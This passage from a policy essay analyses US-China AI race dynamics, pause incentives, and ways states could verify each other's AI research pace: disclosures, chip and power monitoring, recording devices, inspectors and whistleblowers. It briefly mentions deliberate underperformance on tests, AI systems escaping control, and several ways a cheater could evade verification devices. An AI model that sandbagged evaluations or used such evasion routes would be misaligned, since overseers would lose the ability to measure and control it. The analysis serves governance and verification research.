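Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, so uncertainty makes a pause easier here too. Public opinion may also be moving toward a pause. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the thresholds depend on what governments believe, and American opinion polls are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing would put at risk.

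An uneven race is harder to stop. A state with a moderate lead (0.2 on the model's scale) will pause whenever the cost is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those two costs, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, an outcome called Subversion. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

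### The hidden defector

The strongest objection to restraint is that a state could agree to stop, carry on in secret and win. Suppose America is six months ahead and pauses. A secret Chinese project working at the old pace would catch up in six months, and one working three times as fast would need only two. The roles could just as easily be reversed. A pause also weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's own arguments. They doubt that gradual progress could bring a decisive advantage, because rivals would notice it and keep up. If rivals had stopped and failed to detect the secret project, gradual progress might be enough.

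They reply that the defector would also risk losing control of its own system, so a government that understood this danger would have little reason to cheat. The model partly supports this. Between equal states, a government that rated the harm from losing control above 1.6 would keep to the pause even if it were certain it wouldn't be caught. But neither government can see what the other really believes, and one government with more confidence in its engineers would be enough to break the pause.

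Katzke and Futerman also say that checks on compliance needn't be perfect, and another of their examples shows roughly how good they would have to be. In it, America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. To change its mind, the checks would have to lower its estimate of China's chance of success to below 10%.

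They expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which would be easy to see and to distinguish from civilian ones. In a footnote they accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that this caveat already matters, although large-scale automated research still needs many chips. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms eventually to improve so much that widely available hardware would be enough. A pause that relied on counting large data centres would then stop working, even if every government had been honest at the start.

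Sharing AI safety research may be easier than enforcing a pause. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence either. If America published a good method of controlling AI, a secret Chinese project could use it, and both countries would be safer. A drawback is that some methods might also make the rival's AI more useful. Sharing also wouldn't protect America from a rival that kept perfect control of its superintelligence and used it against other countries.

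## How could states show each other how fast their AI research is moving?

A state could already show a rival roughly how many AI chips it has, but it could not yet prove what they are being used for. Even a complete record of the chips' computations might not establish how fast the research is moving.

States need separate checks for the amount of computing, its purpose and the speed of research. Measuring the amount means counting chips and the hours they run. Purpose is harder to check because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and test new training methods in the afternoon. Speed also depends on how good the researchers' ideas are, which can be judged only from the results, especially unreleased models.

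A transparency measure is any step that lets a rival observe or check a state's AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ways of checking by the access they need. Satellites and spies need little or no access, but nearly every other method, from published figures to foreign inspectors on site, needs the watched state's cooperation.

### What companies could report

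Company disclosures are the least intrusive option, because the company decides what to reveal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a graph of pretraining loss over time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the graph shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. The graph is direct evidence about speed, but Pachocki accepts that pretraining loss is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture advances made outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could game the metric. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

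States could also exchange test results for their best models, including internal ones. It would be useful to report how much the computing needed to reach a fixed score falls each year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as one of 14 metrics for tracking automated research. Suppose efficiency used to improve sixfold a year and a laboratory now reports a 36-fold improvement in one year. It has made two years of progress at the old rate (6 × 6 = 36), so its pace multiplier on this measure is 2.

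A laboratory could cheat by submitting a weaker model than its best, or one trained to do badly on purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), lists such deliberate underperformance among the open problems in testing models. Tests can also become too easy to track progress. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's cyberattack tests that they could no longer measure improvement. Companies publish scores for the models they release, but the United States and China have no arrangement for exchanging scores of internal models.

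Reports on how much research AI performs would be better for explaining a speedup than for measuring it. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that include how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and computing's share of the research budget. If a laboratory spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, that share is 75%. The share might rise because AI is replacing researchers, or only because chips have become more expensive, so the metrics work best in combination.

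Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments collect them in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. A rival state might prefer such totals to nothing, but they could hide the company it most needs to know about. For example, if four equally large companies progress at the old pace and a fifth at five times that pace, the average is only 1.8 times the old pace.

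Anthropic already publishes several figures of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of them has a threshold at which the company must slow down. A company could also understate automation by labelling research as product development, and readers could not detect this from the published totals.

States would learn the least about each other's speed from incident notices and hotlines. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which the American and Chinese governments both announced a channel for AI incidents. A laboratory that tripled its pace without an accident would have no incident to report through such a channel, and a government could choose not to report an accident that did happen.

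### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

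A foreign government could learn from these documents how a company thinks about danger and when it releases models, but not how fast its research is moving. Neither law requires a company to publish its pace of progress, the share of research that AI performs or the number of chips it uses. California's most relevant documents, the summaries about internal use, are confidential, and companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53 requires a release report only for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the account Kaplan gave for Anthropic in December, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports reveal more about its pace than the laws require.

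Amodei proposes a stricter law that would require companies to carry out a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If the dates of those assessments became public, outsiders could at least count the internal models.

### Chips and electricity

An agreement that limited large AI projects would probably begin with declarations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have organisations declare in confidence which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. By "large" they mean thousands of advanced chips. Other states would then have to check four things:

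- the chips really did the declared work;
- that work followed the agreed rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large data centres or scattered collections of chips remained hidden.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If the four checks would catch a violation 95%, 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, it could choose a method that faces only the last one, and its chance of being caught would be 30%.

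A chip count shows only how much research a rival could do. No international register of AI chips exists, but states might accept one, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register could still miss smuggled chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. They also assume, to be safe, that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites.

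Meters inside a data centre would record how much electricity the chips used, and inspectors would test the declarations by comparing this with what the declared work should have needed. If the declared work should have needed only 60 of the 100 megawatts used, the owner would have to account for the rest. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the declared work on a separate, secure group of chips.

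Small discrepancies would be harder to interpret. With a 5% margin of error, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which is a large project by Baker and colleagues' definition. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to match their readings to AI work.

### Devices that record what chips compute

Harack and colleagues describe a three-step scheme in which more intrusive devices would record the computing itself without revealing it to the rival.

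1. As the chips run, a device produces short strings of characters from the code and data they use. The strings reveal nothing by themselves, but the owner can't later substitute different code or data without changing them.
2. The owner sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states helped to build and now guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the strings match, run the other state's tests and release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail".

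The recording device could be part of the chip or sit in the network that connects the chips. Some leading chips already have security features that could do part of this job, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic. But China and the United States would have to trust features designed by each other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Network devices avoid some of this difficulty because both sides could inspect or even build them together.

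This is the strongest technical way to check purpose, and it could also give some evidence of speed. If the tests scored every model trained on the chips, a rival could follow the laboratory's progress without seeing the models. A cheater could still do its best work on undeclared chips, tamper with the devices or design data to fool the tests. Baker and colleagues expect owners to find ways around both kinds of device until engineers make substantial progress.

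### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and confirm that recording devices were in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does comparable work at nuclear plants, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods for use with AI. But these visits would reveal little about research. To judge its speed, inspectors would need to see internal test scores and research plans, and talk to staff.

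American companies have started to give outsiders this kind of access. Amodei says that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with roughly the same access as an employee, and that a White House accord encourages the rest of the industry to do the same. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace multiplier still has a wide range, which shows that even this access has limits. A Chinese inspector would almost certainly see less, and a company that wanted to mislead an inspector could keep its best work at another site.

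Employees may notice violations that inspectors miss, so states could agree on protected channels for reporting them and let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple, and whistleblower programmes ready to use. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers who report to American authorities, but an employee who told a foreign inspector about a national AI project could face prosecution as a spy.

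Automation would weaken this check. Suppose each person who knows of a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%.

### A data centre that switches to automated research

Suppose a company has one declared data centre with 100,000 chips. It uses 51% of the computing to serve customers and 19% for research to make its models more capable. It then secretly cuts the customers' share to 19% and raises the research share to 64%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses these percentages to illustrate the opposite shift, which it recommends as a way to slow AI down.

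The company's research computing has risen 3.4-fold. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress depends on research computing to the power of 0.45, so the company's research would move about 1.7 times as fast. That estimate doesn't count the extra work that AI agents do.

| Tool | Would it reveal the switch? |
|---|---|
| Company disclosures and reports on automation | Only if the company is honest or an auditor checks its records |
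| Shared test results | Perhaps months later, when better models appear, but not the cause |
| Incident notices | No |
| Chip declarations and counts | No, because the number of chips is the same |
| Power monitoring | Probably not, unless the pattern of use changes noticeably |
| Devices that record computing | Yes, if the tests can recognise research |
| Inspections | Not from a tour, but possibly from records and interviews |
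| Protected channels for staff | Yes, if somebody who knows comes forward |

Switching chips from serving customers to automated research is hard to detect because an AI agent uses them in much the same way whether it writes code for a customer or for an experiment. Training a large model usually looks different, since thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Power use might give a clue, because customers' demand falls at night while research agents can work around the clock, but the chips' owner could even it out by scheduling other jobs.

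The two differ in who asked for the work and where the results went. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals after an independent audit. The log would record the user, the model and whether the output helped to train another model. An auditor who followed those records could probably catch the switch, unless the company ran its own agents through a fake customer's account. Nobody operates such a system yet. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but they would count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

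A successful audit would prove that the company had moved its chips to research, but the rival would still have to estimate what the research achieved. The formula's 1.7 could be far too high or too low for a particular laboratory.

### How soon could the tools work?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armies and spies. Network devices, the most accessible part of a verification system, could take as little as several months to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years, because companies would have to design the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. The prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons remain poor even after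 five years.

These are estimates of what is technically possible if governments pay for the work and cooperate. If research moves at twice its old pace, it would make ten years of normal progress during five years of preparation. States that wanted checks during the current acceleration would have to begin with audits, interviews and protected channels, and add the devices later.

A working system might still report violations too late. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month the loss of material that could go straight into a bomb, because a state could build a weapon soon afterwards. With AI, the acceptable delay depends on the pace multiplier. Suppose a state can tolerate a rival secretly gaining a lead equal to six months of normal progress. The checks then have to catch a rival moving three times as fast as the state within three months, and one moving ten times as fast within about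 20 days.

Harack and colleagues note that states may want checks to take place some time after the work they cover, so that the results reveal fewer current secrets. A three-month delay might make an agreement easier to sign, but in this example it would use up all the time available at a multiplier of 3.

### What could an outsider check about Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

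Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's claim to be pausing pretraining for six weeks. Its data centres may look as busy as before, because the company has not stopped its other research. The next model's release date won't show whether the pause happened, since companies don't normally announce when pretraining began. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable guess about Anthropic, but the Chinese government would want better evidence.

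Embedded evaluators could check the logs to see whether a large pretraining run began in November or December, and ask the reassigned staff what they now do. To confirm a delay, they would also need plans written before the decision, because the announcement is partly a claim about what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. A start date announced in advance would be much easier to check than a delay announced afterwards.

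A rival would learn little about the speed of research even from a fully verified delay. Lifland reports a model in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the research continues. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's separate promise not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days would matter more. Lifland's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if the company kept this promise throughout the acceleration. The promise would also be easier to check, because an auditor with a complete log of Anthropic's internal computing could see when staff first used the new model and for what.

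## Would seeing more of each other's AI research make states safer?

Seeing more of a rival's AI research would make a state less likely to attack by mistake, but it could make an attack more likely if the rival really is far ahead. Openness is therefore safest when the two sides are nearly level, and it works best if it begins before either has a large lead.

### Is the danger uncertainty or speed?

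Sarah Kreps, in a volume written with colleagues, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster race would be safer if rivals could follow it. They would need to see test results, the size of training runs and the use of computing power, but not a model's design or training data.

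Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and rival governments could run such forecasts under shared rules. She accepts that leaders might trust the results too much. The forecasts would also depend on the information each side supplied, and a state with a secret lead would have good reason to hide it.

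Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because companies in a close race cut corners. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, they typically reported a few days or weeks of outside testing, though Brundage thinks better safety procedures explain some of the change. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did.

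Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since these forecasts looks more like what Brundage predicted. If he is right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, and shortening it further would gain little.

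Greater speed can also make the uncertainty worse. Suppose AGI is 24 months of normal progress away. A developer with a pace multiplier of 2 would get there in 12 months, and a rival that still assumed the old pace would be wrong by 12 months. With a multiplier of 3, the developer would need only eight months, and the rival would be wrong by 16. As hidden progress speeds up, the rival's error grows and it has less time to correct it. So Kreps's argument is a case for visibility, because speed helps only if visibility comes with it. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping other developers, which suggests that it would.

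Visibility may also encourage the corner-cutting that worries Brundage. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams and found that the risk of disaster rose as the teams learned more about each other's abilities. A team has a clear reason to skip a safety test if it knows a rival is just behind, and may be more careful if it doesn't know where its rivals stand. Openness between closely matched states might therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of accidents.

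### What a better warning does to the odds

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is near runaway self-improvement. It has an indicator, perhaps a pattern in chip use combined with reports from a spy, that raises an alarm in 80% of true cases. It also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the government's belief after an alarm should be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135,

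or about 30%. If a better indicator gives false alarms in only 2% of harmless cases, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.059, or about 68%. False alarms fall from 9.5% to 1.9% of all cases.

The government's next step depends on how sure it must be before it attacks. The table compares the 26% threshold from the earlier bargaining example with a more cautious one of 50%.

| In 1,000 cases, 50 of them real | No indicator | 10% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
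|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after an alarm | No alarms | 30% | 68% |
| Belief without an alarm | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Attacks with a threshold of 26% | 0 | 135, of which 95 are mistaken | 59, of which 19 are mistaken |
| Attacks with a threshold of 50% | 0 | 0 | 59, of which 19 are mistaken |

With the lower threshold, the better indicator prevents 76 mistaken attacks. But poor information can be worse than none. A government with no indicator would not have attacked anyone, since 5% is well below 26%.

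For the more cautious government, the better indicator makes things worse. It would not have attacked if it put the chance that its rival was close at 30%, but it does at 68%. Of its 59 attacks, 19 hit a harmless project. A perfect indicator would prevent these mistakes, but it would still leave 50 attacks on rivals that really were close, because the government would still fear what a rival will do once it is stronger.

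The result reverses if the government starts out too frightened. Suppose it believes the chance is 40% when the true rate is still 5%. With a threshold of 26% and no indicator, it would attack in all 1,000 cases, 950 of them by mistake. With either indicator, the absence of an alarm would lower its belief to 13% or less, so it would attack only after an alarm. Mistaken attacks would fall to 95 with the weaker indicator and 19 with the better one.

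These figures depend on the rival's behaviour staying the same. If Debs and Monteiro's theory of visible arming applied here, better indicators might also reduce the number of real cases, though the profit motive for automating research would remain.

### When openness calms and when it tempts

The missile gap of the late 1950s shows both effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, American analysts estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, which put the United States well ahead.

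This calmed Washington, because its fear had been exaggerated. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described America's nuclear superiority, and Moscow knew that its bluff had failed. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. Cuba is an awkward example for Kreps, because the most dangerous crisis on her list came after the Americans had learned the truth about Soviet missiles, although each side still misjudged what the other would do.

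When rivals are roughly level, openness is mostly reassuring. Each learns that the other has not pulled ahead, and neither has much to gain from a desperate attack. Openness also helps when a state has overestimated its rival, as the Americans had. But it can cause alarm when a state has underestimated its rival. In the earlier example, where a six-month lead grows to 18 months in half a year, a follower that assumes the old pace sees no emergency, but an honest report would show it that the gap had tripled.

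The follower would probably find out eventually, and a late surprise could be worse. If the leader reported its progress monthly from the start, the gap in this example would grow by two months between reports. The two governments could discuss each increase while it was still small, and the leader could offer something in return. If a government instead revealed the whole 18-month gap during a crisis over Taiwan, its rival would have little time to respond calmly.

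How easily an attack could destroy the project also matters. Suppose attacking would harm the follower 40% as much as the loss it wants to prevent. If the attack has an 80% chance of working, it is worthwhile once the follower is more than 50% sure that the danger is real (0.4 / 0.8). If spare sites and backups cut the chance of success below 40%, the attack isn't worthwhile even if the follower is certain. A leader whose project is hard to destroy can therefore be open with less risk than one whose work depends on a single data centre.

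Openness is most dangerous when a state has a large, real lead and its project is easy to disrupt. Proof of the lead gives the follower a reason to attack, and information about the site makes the attack easier. A government in that position would do better to make its project harder to disrupt before it reveals much, although the preparations might themselves look suspicious.

Some information is useful without revealing who is ahead or how fast either side's research is moving. Mazarr wants states to get better at tracing attacks and at spotting AI systems that have escaped control. If a power grid fails because an AI agent malfunctioned, evidence of the cause could stop the victim from blaming a foreign government.

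### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse the openness that would reassure their rivals. Inspections under an agreement to limit arms must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and then no agreement can last.

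In their model, State B might arm in secret while State A watches for it. Between one check and the next, B's secret work succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A discovers it with probability τ. Leaving out the small discount for delay, B will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

S is the most A can offer B for complying, which B loses once A learns of the cheating. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than with the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of the secret work.

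Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If the secret work has a 10% chance of success between checks, A must be able to discover it at least 44% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the right-hand side rises to 11, while the left-hand side can never exceed 10. Even perfect detection would then fail to deter B, because B would too often finish before the next check. Faster AI research would raise the chance of success between checks in the same way, so an inspection schedule that worked at the old pace might stop working unless the visits became more frequent.

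More intrusive inspections raise τ, but they can also improve A's chances in a war. Coe and Vaynman found this tradeoff in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

- After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had banned weapons to hide. Its leaders believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept foreign suspicions alive and contributed to the war of 2003.
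- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weak, but Britain feared they would expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without any inspections.
- During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the few cases where these would give little else away.

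Iraq is the most troubling case for AI because an innocent state may refuse inspection for the same reasons as a guilty one. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

An inspector at an AI laboratory could learn where the most important chips are, how the cooling works and which engineers the project could not do without, all of which would help a saboteur. Sharing an internal test score would reveal much less. It could correct a rival's mistaken belief about how far apart the two states are without helping the rival choose targets, but it couldn't prove that no better model existed at another site. To prove that, a state would have to open almost everything to inspectors, so the most reassuring option would also make sabotage easiest.

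Coe and Vaynman's model optimistically assumes that a state sometimes misses its rival's cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. Signs of accelerating AI research can cause both errors, so an inspection regime would also have to clear innocent projects convincingly, which probably requires even more access.

### Silence, bluff and one-sided openness

Kreps recognises that openness could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage. She expects democracies to be more willing to publish test results, because doing so can signal restraint or help build alliances. A state that hopes for a temporary advantage would prefer secrecy. She proposes proceeding in small steps that each side can check, so that neither risks much at once.

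The United States is already open in a one-sided way, because its companies publish figures on how much their AI research is accelerating. This may spare Beijing some false alarms about American research, but it does nothing to reduce American fears about a hidden Chinese project. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state in the lead may attack to protect its monopoly, those American fears matter at least as much as Chinese ones. China would then gain from showing that it had no secret breakthrough, but it could also reveal how far behind it was and lose bargaining power, as Khrushchev did.

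A state that starts to publish may also find it hard to stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If an AI company that had reported its internal scores every few months suddenly stopped, a foreign analyst might draw a similar conclusion, even if the company had stopped only on its lawyers' advice. It is therefore better for a company to publish a few figures that it can keep reporting than to publish many and later stop.

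Deliberate deception weakens the indicators. Suppose a rival hides its work, so that the better indicator catches only 40% of true cases instead of 80%. An alarm then raises belief only to 51% instead of 68%. Without an alarm, belief is about 3% instead of 1%, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. This also hurts an honest rival, which can't fully show that it has nothing to hide.

Companies that exaggerate their progress to attract investors make false alarms more common. If the false-alarm rate rose from 2% back to 10%, a government's confidence that an alarm was true would fall from 68% to 30%. The government might then ignore all such reports, including the true ones, or take a boast literally and attack.

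A state that catches a rival cheating may be unable to prove it, because publishing the evidence could expose the spy or technique that produced it. Coe and Vaynman point out that this could make later cheating harder to detect. A government might therefore accuse its rival without showing its evidence, and an innocent rival would have no way to correct the error.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

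The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

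The US and Chinese governments restarted talks on AI after Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

Expectations for the US-China talks on AI were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. ThePrint quoted Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. This is the closest published accounts come to a Chinese complaint about what happens inside American laboratories.

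US and Chinese economic officials met in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of wider consultations on the economy and trade.

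Both governments announced that Xi's state visit to Washington later that week had produced agreements to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

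Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports four aims: to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and warn each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

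The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" across their whole relationship. Xi asked for closer coordination on the security risks of AI, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention a session of the new AI dialogue.

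Research speed is not on any published version of the agenda. Talks about testing models before release could come close to addressing it, but they would not cover models that a company uses only internally. An agreed definition of a frontier model would also help, because governments can't compare progress until they agree on what to measure.

The channel they have agreed on is still among the safer kinds of openness. A warning that a laboratory has lost control of an AI agent could prevent a false accusation of sabotage, and it needn't reveal where the laboratory's chips are or how far ahead the laboratory is. The channel would be most useful if officials also used it to ask questions, for example about a sudden change in security at a data centre.

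Competition continues alongside the talks. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the fate of a trade truce.
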